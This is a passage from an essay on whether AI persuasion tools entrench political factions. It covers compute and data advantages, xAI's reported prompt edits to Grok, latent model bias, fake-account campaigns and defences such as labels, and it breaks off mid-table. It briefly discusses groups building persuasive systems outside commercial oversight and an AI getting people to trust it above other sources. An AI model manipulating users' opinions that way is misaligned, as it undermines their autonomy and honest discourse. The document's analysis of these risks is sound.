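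The tools are also too common to set rich campaigns apart. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* reports that 87% of campaigns and strategists surveyed in the summer of 2026 were using AI in their work. But richer campaigns can still buy more airtime.

Building a leading AI model costs far more than making an advertisement, but the extra computing power that richer actors can buy may give them only a small advantage in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computing power adds only 1.6 points of persuasion. If so, a side with 60 units of computing power would gain about 0.3 points over a side with 40, in conversations that move people by about ten points. In the contest formula this corresponds to an r of about 0.07, and the richer side would win 51%.

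Post-training narrows the gap further. Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness helped a small open model much more than it helped commercial ones. The small model went from about half to about three quarters as persuasive as the best version of GPT-4o, which moved people by nearly 12 points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues think this is dangerous because groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems without the safeguards of commercial ones and use them to promote radical ideologies. They think the method could work even better, because their software compared only replies written under the same instruction.

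However, the software that chose among the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, a large model, which the researchers had trained through a service that OpenAI sells. A group that wanted to escape OpenAI's oversight would have to train an open model to do the choosing, and the experiments did not test how well that works. At nine minutes per conversation and the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, a set of training conversations as large as the researchers' would cost the group about $170,000. A Senate campaign could afford that, but most school board candidates could not. If someone released such a system publicly, later users would pay almost nothing.

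The best evidence on the other side comes from the same experiments, which found a 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's undisclosed post-training and warn that powerful actors with privileged access to such techniques could gain a substantial advantage. OpenAI sold the more persuasive version to everyone, so no faction benefited more than another. The danger would come from a developer that kept its most persuasive model for itself or its political allies.

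### Data

Campaigns collect two kinds of data: facts about individual voters and records of which arguments work. Once a conversation has begun, a party with a detailed file on every voter would have hardly any advantage over a party with no files. In the 2025 experiments, the gain from personalisation was less than a twentieth of the average persuasive effect.

Such files are more useful for deciding whom to talk to. A campaign that knows which voters are undecided wastes fewer messages on people who will never change their minds. Experiments don't measure this benefit because the researchers have already recruited the audience. But if AI makes conversations very cheap, wasted ones matter less, and a campaign without good files can contact everybody.

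Records of what persuades people are probably the greater advantage, because developers can train a model on them. Campaigns that text voters with AI have started to collect these records. AI texting programs also let campaigns talk with far more people than their staff and volunteers could reach, according to CBS News. This helps candidates with few volunteers, such as Ace Parsi, who was challenging a Republican congressman in one of the most Republican states.

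One texting firm's 35,000 conversations in the midterms come fairly close to the 56,283 the researchers used. But the researchers knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. A campaign usually sees only people's replies, and someone who texts back "good point" may still vote for the other side.

The owner of a popular assistant could overcome both problems on a scale no campaign could match. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users discussed a political question with it, there would be 90,000 conversations a week, and OpenAI could ask a sample of those users what they thought before and after the conversation.

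How much an owner would gain depends on how quickly the benefit of additional conversations shrinks. If a model can learn most of what there is to learn about persuading people from 50,000 conversations, 50 million will not help much more. Kokotajlo's argument about learning from millions of conversations implies that the benefit would keep growing. The small effect of personalisation is some evidence against this, although no experiment has trained a model on nearly that many conversations.

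### Control of a popular assistant

The owner of a widely used assistant already has people's attention, and what the assistant emphasises can influence even those who only want facts.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Participants read summaries of a strike by 65,000 workers in Seattle in 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, as a liberal, or as a conservative. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative)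 to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, historian and teacher | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

GPT-4o's default summaries, written without political instructions, moved readers about half as far to the left as the deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues attribute this to latent bias, a slant acquired in training that can affect a model's answers without anyone asking for it. They also found that GPT-4o tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events, including protests against unions.

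The result is fragile. The default summaries shifted opinion by only a tenth of a point, and the effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. Further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect on the whole sample. The comparison also has no neutral baseline, so the difference would look the same if Wikipedia's summaries leaned right and GPT-4o's were balanced. Participants had to read the summaries, so the study doesn't measure how many people would seek them out.

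Latent bias can persist even when an owner tries to change it. In the same study, liberal summaries moved all three groups of readers, while conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write as a conservative may have conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

Elon Musk's xAI seems to have met a similar obstacle with Grok. It changed Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. PolitiFact lists several episodes from 2025. In February, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Musk in answers about people who spread misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI told it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are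 biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Soon afterwards, as Fortune (2025) reported, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The *New York Times* put questions from a survey of political ideology to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes most of the changes as simple edits to the prompt, which let xAI shift the answers quickly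 and cheaply.

So an owner can shift a chatbot's politics in days at almost no cost, but only crudely, and crude changes are hard to hide. In July, users could read Grok's new instructions because xAI publishes them, and its answers were odd enough to make the news. A company that adjusted its model gently through post-training would leave no such instructions to read, and each answer might look reasonable by itself.

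Cheap tools do less to offset unequal control of the models than to offset unequal money and data. A small faction can download an open model and turn it into an assistant with its own politics, but that doesn't give it 900 million users. Competition between the large companies is a better safeguard, as long as they don't all share the same political leaning.

### Shaping what chatbots read

People can influence an assistant they do not own through the web pages it draws on, and this costs much less than building one. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, built CampSight, which shows candidates the answers chatbots give voters about them. The group's chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over those answers.

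One candidate was running for the board of the Denver area's transit district. When voters asked about the election, chatbots often gave uncertain answers or replied that the office wasn't real. The candidate arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, because the site would not list the race otherwise. As a result, voters and the opponents were better informed and the chatbots had better information to draw on, without a rich donor's involvement.

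This kind of influence probably has an r well below 1. When a chatbot has no information about a candidate, a single reliable page can change its whole answer. There are already millions of pages about a president, so another thousand would make little difference. But consultants now sell the service to those who can pay. Tim Chambers of the consultancy Dewey Square told Marketplace that candidates need to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that chatbots draw on. A well-funded group could also publish dozens of sites that look independent, as someone seems to have done with the suspicious "local news" sites found before the midterms.

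Governments can influence chatbots on a much larger scale than a small party can. Audits in 2023 found that ChatGPT's Chinese answers contained more disinformation than its English ones and repeated the Chinese government's positions more often. This could happen without any plan to influence ChatGPT, because a government that controls what people publish in a language also controls much of the text from which models learn that language.

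In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford describes a pessimistic scenario for where this competition might lead if models persuade best with facts. Rival camps first search for facts that suit them, then invent some, and finally try to take over the institutions that produce facts, so that the "right" ones get into the models. He notes that much of this already happens without AI. He doubts that facts will lose all their value, because people can still rely on many of them even if some are corrupted. But his scenario would favour the rich, since capturing a university or a statistics office costs far more than writing a Ballotpedia profile.

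### The marketplace of arguments

Some philosophers think unequal control would be a problem even if AI argued no better than people do. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) accepts that some worries about persuasive AI are overblown. He mainly worries that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", by which he means the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions.

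One side could gain an advantage just by producing more arguments. A think tank may need weeks to produce a good case for lower taxes, while a model can produce a thousand versions in an afternoon. If people mostly repeat arguments they have come across, the side with more versions in circulation will seem to have the better case. This could do harm even if every argument were sound and every fact true, because people would no longer see a fair sample of each side's arguments, as with the policy makers in the tobacco simulations.

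A strong counterargument is that AI makes persuasion more equal. Few companies can build a leading model, but anyone can rent one for a few dollars, and open models are free to download. A village group that opposes a new road can now produce the kind of report that once required a consultant. Public arguments may become more varied as people who could never afford such help start to use AI.

More arguments do not give readers more time, however. Someone with ten minutes for the road question will read two or three arguments, whether twenty exist or twenty thousand. Choosing those few gives more influence than writing the rest, and search engines and assistants increasingly do the choosing. McKenna's worry is therefore more convincing about the companies that own popular assistants than about rich campaigns that only use AI to write.

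### Why a government might prefer a divided public

If a few actors gained great power over opinion, they might not want everyone to agree with them. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, builds a mathematical model of a ruling elite that can pay to change how many people support a policy. The elite needs a majority to act and does not know which policy it will want in future. The mathematics is the same whether the elite is public-spirited or selfish.

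An example shows why such an elite might undermine support for its own policy. Suppose 80% of people support what the elite wants this year, but there is an even chance it will want the opposite next year. Getting its way is worth 100 to it each time. Moving opinion by d percentage points costs d²/10, so 10 points cost 10, 20 points cost 40 and 30 points cost 90.

If the government leaves opinion alone, there is an even chance that it will have to spend 90 next year to lower support to 50%, where it can choose either policy, so its expected cost is 45. If it instead spends 10 this year to lower support to 70%, it can still choose the policy it wants now, and it faces an even chance of spending 40 next year. Its expected total cost is then 30, because a divided public is cheaper to win over when the government changes its mind.

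If persuasion cost two and a half times as much, the government would drop the plan, because its expected cost would be 75, compared with 50 for giving up on any change next year. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion never slows the movement towards one.

The result changes in a second version of the model, where two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is then risky for whoever governs, because the rival can move it just as easily. The government may prefer a majority so large that the rival will not pay to overturn it, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". If getting one's way is again worth 100, the size of that majority depends on the price of persuasion.

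| Cost of moving opinion by 10 points | Furthest a rival would pay to move it | Support at which the policy is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 70% |
| 10 | 32 points | 82% |
| 4 | 50 points | 100% |

As persuasion gets cheaper, a government that wants to lock in a policy has to build a larger consensus behind it. Below a price of 4 in the model, no majority is safe, so the government has no reason to build one. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, both elites again keep the public close to an even split when persuasion is very cheap.

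The two elites pay the same price for persuasion, so neither has better tools, but cheap persuasion still leaves the public divided. Equal access might therefore prevent one faction from taking over without making the society any better at settling questions.

Polarisation in this model means only that people are far from unanimous. A country split evenly over daylight saving time counts as fully polarised, even if the disagreement causes no hostility. The model also assumes that whoever governs can set public support at any level by paying for it, and that the opposition has no influence until its turn comes. Neither assumption fits a democracy with a free press. Persuasion also still seems expensive in everyday use, given how little Kalla's covert chatbot achieved.

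## Attention to emerging risks

Kokotajlo's fifth premise is that a society divided into entrenched factions gives less attention to emerging risks. That is, if two societies face the same new danger with the same evidence, the more factional one will take longer to notice the danger, agree that it is real, or act on it.

### Noticing, agreeing and acting

A society can miss a danger because factional conflict takes up its attention. It can notice the danger but treat it as part of an existing dispute, so that people's views depend on which side they were already on. Or it can agree about the danger and still fail to act together, for instance because neither party wants the other to get the credit.

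An effective response usually requires all three steps to go well, so moderate damage at every step can do a lot of harm overall. If each step had an 80% chance of going well, to use invented figures, a society would respond effectively to about 51% of the dangers it faces. If conflict lowered each chance to 70%, that share would fall to about 34%.

Attention is limited because newspapers have only so many pages and legislatures only so many days. Some of the best evidence that this limit affects policy comes from natural disasters. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the American government was less likely to send relief when other stories dominated the news. They estimate that a disaster during the Olympic Games needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary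 day to have the same chance of relief. The Olympics don't affect how much help disaster victims need, so the difference very probably comes from attention.

A permanent quarrel between parties might crowd out other subjects in the same way. But journalists like to cover conflict, so a danger that the parties fight over will get plenty of attention, although the fight will make agreement harder. Polarisation is therefore unlikely to cause both neglect of a danger and failure to agree on it at the same time.

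### How party cues work

A party cue is any sign of where a party stands on a question. Most people have no time to study a new danger, so they rely on cues from politicians they already trust, which is often reasonable. They may also become suspicious of a position because the other party supports it. Once leaders on both sides have spoken, a question that had nothing to do with party can divide voters almost as much as a long-standing partisan issue.

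In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a strict welfare programme. When they weren't told the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which programme their party supported, they followed the party, and the content made almost no difference. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock found that party positions had a weaker effect. When he gave people a fuller description of a policy, its content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. Party positions should therefore matter most for dangers that people know little about.

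A small model gives a sense of scale. Suppose a share s of each party's voters would worry about a danger if left to themselves, but a share c in each party adopts whatever view its leaders express. If one party's leaders warn of the danger and the other's dismiss it, then

worried voters in the first party = (1 − c) × s + c

worried voters in the second party = (1 − c) × s.

The gap between the parties equals c, the share of voters who follow their leaders, so a gap of 30 points would need only three voters in ten to do so. Real gaps also have other causes, such as religion and where people live, so this is only a rough guide.

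### Climate change

In the late 1990s, about half of American Democrats and about half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans, according to *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008). In the model, a gap of that size corresponds to about one voter in three following a cue.

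In the autumn of 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned publicly for an international climate treaty. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after this campaign and found that average opinion had barely changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards Clinton's position and strong Republicans had not. Clinton's Republican successor rejected the treaty in 2001. In 2009, only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap emissions, although their party's presidential candidate had proposed a cap the year before.

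*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010. Politicians' positions and the state of the economy best explained changes in public concern. New scientific information had little effect, and extreme weather had no detectable effect. This kind of analysis cannot fully separate cause from effect, because politicians also follow their voters.

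It is also unclear which party's cues influenced voters. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula found that news reports carried messages from Democratic politicians more often than from sceptical Republicans, and that Republican voters' scepticism tended to rise after the Democratic messages. If they are right, many Republicans were reacting against their opponents more than following their own leaders. In that case, a party that warns of a real danger could lead the other party's supporters to doubt it.

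The United States acted on climate change despite polarisation, but polarisation made that action easy to undo. In 2022 Congress passed its largest climate law without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back much of it. AI persuasion had no part in the original partisan split over climate, most of which developed before news feeds had a mass audience and long before language models could generate arguments.

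### COVID-19

Almost everyone noticed the pandemic, and at the start the parties could still act together. In March 2020 the US Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0. A partisan divide over vaccines came later. In September 2021, surveys by the health research organisation KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose. By then, the differences in vaccination rates between white, Black and Hispanic adults had almost disappeared.

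Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) matched death records with voter registration in Florida and Ohio to compare excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years). Before vaccines were available to all adults, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates. From then until the end of 2021, the rate was 7.7 percentage points, or 43%, higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The researchers did not know who had been vaccinated, and the two groups differed in other ways. But the gap appeared when vaccines became available and was concentrated in counties with low vaccination rates, so differences in vaccination are the most likely explanation.

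Endorsements from Republican politicians could reduce the partisan divide in vaccination. Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) showed unvaccinated Republicans a video in which either Republican or Democratic politicians endorsed the vaccine. Those who saw Republicans were 7% more willing to get vaccinated than those who saw Democrats. Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues (2023) paid for online advertisements showing Donald Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News, and ran them in about 1,000 randomly chosen counties with low vaccination rates. They estimate that the advertisements led to about 104,000 more vaccinations at less than a dollar each, though the estimate is imprecise.

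Recommendation algorithms chose much of what people read about vaccines, but language models were not being used to argue with the public. Both cases support the claim that factional conflict can make people discount a danger. They also show that ordinary politics can do this without help from AI. A partisan gap over AI risk would therefore not by itself be evidence that AI persuasion had caused it.

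### What Democrats and Republicans think about AI

In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 46% of Democrats (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). By June 2025, the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The Democratic share had risen steadily from 31% in 2021.

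Support for AI rules was broad. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). In February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* concluded from Ipsos data that AI was not yet a partisan issue. A Vanderbilt University poll the following month found slightly more support for regulation among Republicans than among Democrats (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026).

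Polls from autumn 2026 show larger gaps on some questions. An AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), covered the speed of development. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, summarised in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, covered particular dangers. The table compares both with the Vanderbilt poll, a May poll by Fox News (2026) and a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, *Trump and AI* (2026).

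| Poll in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, March | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| Fox News, May | Put protecting the public first | 83% | 77% |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% |
| Los Angeles Times, October | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| The Pulse of NH, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
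| The Pulse of NH, October | High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% |
| The Pulse of NH, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

The questions differ, so the table does not show that the gap grew from March to October. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that views of AI did not closely follow party. Pew's results are better evidence of change because its question stayed the same. In two years, Democrats went from 13 points less worried than Republicans to one point more worried.

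The size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans seems to depend on whether the danger resembles an old dispute. The parties have argued about economic inequality for generations, and the gap on that danger is 30 points. The gap is 16 points on extinction and 13 on people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. Majorities of both parties see a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, a danger that doesn't obviously resemble any older dispute.

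The cue model produces the 16-point gap on whether AI is bad for society if 56% of each party think so on their own and about one voter in six follows party leaders instead. That is half the share needed for the climate and vaccine gaps. But the model can fit any two percentages, so the fit doesn't show that cues caused the gap. Democrats may distrust AI more because they distrust the president who promotes it.

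The Washington Times (2026) connects the divide to the change of government. In an Axios Harris poll, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same views of AI companies in 2024 but were far apart by 2026, after the Trump administration had taken up AI development and deregulation. Trust in regulators also seems to depend on who governs. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while the figures for the European Union were almost reversed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the same pattern in February 2026 and describes it as a change from earlier years. If these views do depend on who governs, they may reverse again under a Democratic president, whereas the climate divide has outlasted several changes of government.

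Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", a very clear party cue, but many of his voters had not followed him. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Republican voters may be resisting the cue, or many may not have heard it by then.

Neither party has established itself as the one to trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small advantage. A week later, *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (Rasmussen Reports) gave Democrats a large one. In October, the AP-NORC poll found that few people thought either party was better on AI.

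By late 2026, AI regulation is partly a partisan issue. Most voters in both parties want safety and human control, but they disagree about how fast AI should develop and whom to trust with regulating it. Six in ten Democrats want to coordinate regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans want the United States to act alone, according to Fox News. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead of China. People seem to recognise the danger already but have difficulty acting on it together.

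### The race for New York's 12th district

Both sides of the argument about AI regulation spent heavily in the midterms. Leading the Future is a network of political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections. It supports replacing separate state AI laws with national rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First and a rival network to support candidates who favour regulation. Both networks work with both parties, so the money has not divided along party lines.

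The most expensive test was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York law requiring AI developers to be more open about safety. Leading the Future spent more than $7 million on advertisements against him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that groups partly funded by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, then spent more than $10 million supporting him. Spending by AI groups on both sides passed $27 million by the end.

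Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* explains why the result is little guide to the power of AI money. Lasher was the favourite from the start, backed by the district's retiring congressman, the state's governor and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Adding that to Leading the Future's $8 million makes the two sides' outside spending nearly equal. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him better known. Lasher also rejected both AI camps in his victory speech.

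The advertisements appealed to concerns that voters already had. Leading the Future's first advertisement criticised Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. Later ones attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that many Democrats dislike because of its work on immigration enforcement. In Texas, the same network described a Republican it supported as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. A voter could see these advertisements many times without learning anything about the dangers of AI.

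### Fake accounts and paid influencers

Some of the influence on AI policy was hidden. The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI safety and so has a side in this dispute, alleges that more than 400 fake accounts promoted the interests of the chipmaker Nvidia from November 2025. Model Republic's report on the network, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, describes thousands of posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Most were about export controls, the American rules on which AI chips companies may sell to China. Others dismissed concerns about AI and attacked Anthropic for its views on safety. The accounts replied more than 100 times to one leading supporter of export controls.

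The Midas Project traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed, but has not shown who paid for the posts. Nvidia told the group that it had recently learned of the accounts and had so far failed to find out who was behind them. *Jensen's affair with a woman suspected of spying for China* (Mark, 2026) reports that the Washington Post also identified about 400 such accounts. This lends some support to the claim that the network exists, but not to any claim about who ran it.

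The accounts do not look like the work of capable AI. Six of them made the same point in nearly the same words, and one posted the same reply three times in eight minutes. A language model could easily have varied the wording. The operators could still have used AI for other posts, but conventional methods would be enough to explain what the Midas Project found.

A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, alleges that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to share articles on AI policy, mostly without disclosing it. The evidence is a set of tracking links connected to the marketing company Urban Legend, which declined to comment. The investigation identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, and only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia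 sales in China* notes that nothing conclusively links Nvidia to the campaigns. AI itself had a small role, since many of the apparently unpaid editorials on one of the websites seemed to be AI-generated.

Many of the promoted articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and opponents of chip sales used similar language. When a wave of pro-Nvidia posts appeared in January 2026, the Republican congressman Brian Mast accused influencers of copying the company's talking points, including a spelling mistake. He also called Nvidia a "woke DEI company", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). Whether China should have advanced chips is a technical and strategic question, but both camps presented it to conservatives as a test of loyalty.

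In August 2026 X said that about 200 of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts it had identified had posted against AI data centres, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X was not a neutral party, because its owner also runs an AI company. Some commentators nevertheless took the finding as confirmation that Chinese propaganda was shaping American opinion, as Deseret News' *chinese social media bots push anti data center talking points* (2026) reports. In Utah, where anger over a proposed data centre had helped to unseat the president of the state senate in June, residents had local reasons to object. A few fake accounts can therefore harm public debate without persuading anyone, if they give people an excuse to dismiss a real concern as foreign propaganda.

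None of this shows that AI persuasion helped to make AI risk partisan. The change of government, rivalry with China and fear for jobs are enough to explain the divide, and the covert campaigns mostly relied on people or crude automation. AI persuasion could still have had an effect too small for polls to detect. To find it, researchers would have to know what chatbots had told people about AI and compare the opinions of people who were told different things.

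### Objections to the premise

One reply to Kokotajlo is that a visible disaster can overcome factional loyalty, as the hole in the ozone layer did. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1988 the Senate approved a treaty against the chemicals responsible by 83 votes to 0, under a Republican president. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals at a bearable cost, so few people had much reason to fight the treaty. Slowing AI development would cost powerful companies far more, and many voters fear that China would gain from it. Americans kept arguing about climate change despite extreme weather, and about vaccines despite a million American deaths from COVID-19. An incident is more likely to unite people if its cause is obvious and the parties have not yet taken sides.

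The present agreement on AI is a stronger objection. About eight in ten Americans consider it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, despite feeds, partisan media and nearly four years of widely used chatbots. People noticed this danger during a period of intense party conflict, which counts against the idea that such conflict leaves no attention for anything else. The evidence is still compatible with a weaker claim, that conflict makes it harder to agree on a response. The agreement itself also may not last, since the parties' voters held similar views on climate change in the late 1990s and were far apart a decade later.

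Persuasion tools can also draw attention to a danger. The advertisements with Trump drew attention to COVID-19, and the campaign for Bores raised AI safety with voters who might otherwise have ignored it. But the tools work just as well for false alarms, and they cost money. If public awareness of dangers depends on these tools, people will hear most about the dangers with rich advocates, and a danger that nobody can profit from opposing may get no campaign.

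## Defences and whether they keep pace

A defence against persuasion tools keeps pace if it grows stronger as they do. A team that can check 100 claims a day falls behind when AI multiplies the number of false claims by ten. A warning that halves any persuasive effect does better, because it removes 5 points from an effect of 10 and 10 points from an effect of 20. The remaining effect still doubles, though, from 5 points to 10.

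### How hard people are to fool

The oldest defence is people's own suspicion. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most theories of propaganda assume. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews experiments in which people check messages against what they already believe and judge whether the source is competent and means well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he gave an evolutionary explanation, which is that communication survives only if both sides gain from it on average, because listeners whom it harmed would evolve to stop listening. For example, some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs can trust this sign of fitness because a sick gazelle cannot do it. Humans accept far more information from one another than chimpanzees do, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely only because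 they check it.

Barnes made a narrower evolutionary argument about short exchanges with people we have no reason to trust. *Risks from AI persuasion* also describes how an AI could get round this defence without changing anyone's mind permanently, by getting people to trust it above other sources and come back to it before the effect wears off.

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he was not worried about language models, though he added that he knew little about them. His main reason was that people have limited attention and the internet already holds more articles than they will read. The small effects found outside the laboratory support him. But the discussion was mostly about articles and books rather than conversations. He thinks people ignore much of what the media tell them partly because they cannot argue back, whereas a good argument from someone they can question often changes their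 minds. People can question a chatbot, so his theory gives some reason to expect the large effects that experiments find.

Whether those effects are harmful depends on how well people can tell good arguments from bad ones, and participants in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at spotting inaccurate claims. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) suggests that training chatbots to be useful may also give them qualities that get past people's usual checks. For example, a fluent explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge, but a model can be fluent about anything. Maynard's suggestion is still only a hypothesis. *Book Review*, a critique of Mercier on the blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

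Stafford expects that if invented facts corrupt models, people will trust those models less. Suspicion would then grow with the problem, but only where people discover the errors. A user soon notices when an assistant recommends a restaurant that has closed, but may never notice a wrong figure about immigration.

### What distrust costs

Suspicion also leads people to reject true information, which Mercier considers the bigger problem today. People who refuse vaccines have usually heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it. He puts fake news at 2% or 3% of what circulates on social networks. If 97 of every 100 items are true, a campaign that makes people slightly more likely to reject any item, true or false, would lead them to reject about 32 more true items for each additional false one. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*,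 used simulations to argue for putting more effort into getting people to accept reliable information. The case for distrust is stronger in the most persuasive chatbot conversations, where nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. There, the same campaign would lead people to reject a little over two more true claims for each additional false one.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. People believed fewer falsehoods but also became more sceptical. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* suggests that such scepticism may partly reflect study design, for instance when researchers show participants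 more false items than true ones. It also cites a meta-analysis in which teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance improved their ability to tell true from false.

People who come to trust every source less can also end up relying more on their own group. Suppose a woman thinks her own party's sources are right 80% of the time and other sources 70%. A report from her own side then multiplies her odds that a claim is true by 4, and a contrary report from outside divides them by 2.33, so two outside reports outweigh one from her own side. If she lowers both estimates by 15 percentage points, the factors become 1.86 and 1.22, and it takes four. Vigilance therefore weakens Kokotajlo's first premise, that AI makes persuasion stronger, but can support the third, that factions become entrenched. A faction's leaders can make this worse by teaching members to distrust only outsiders.

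### Labels and warnings

Many proposals would require a label on text written by AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels make the text less persuasive. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. This effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, and by 1.0 points between the AI label and the human label. Both differences could easily be chance.

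*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews some earlier experiments in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive if they thought a machine had written them. The results need not conflict, because an argument can influence people even if they rate it poorly.

A label that reveals a chatbot's purpose works much better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the researchers varied what people learned about it.

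| What participants saw | Change in attitude, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
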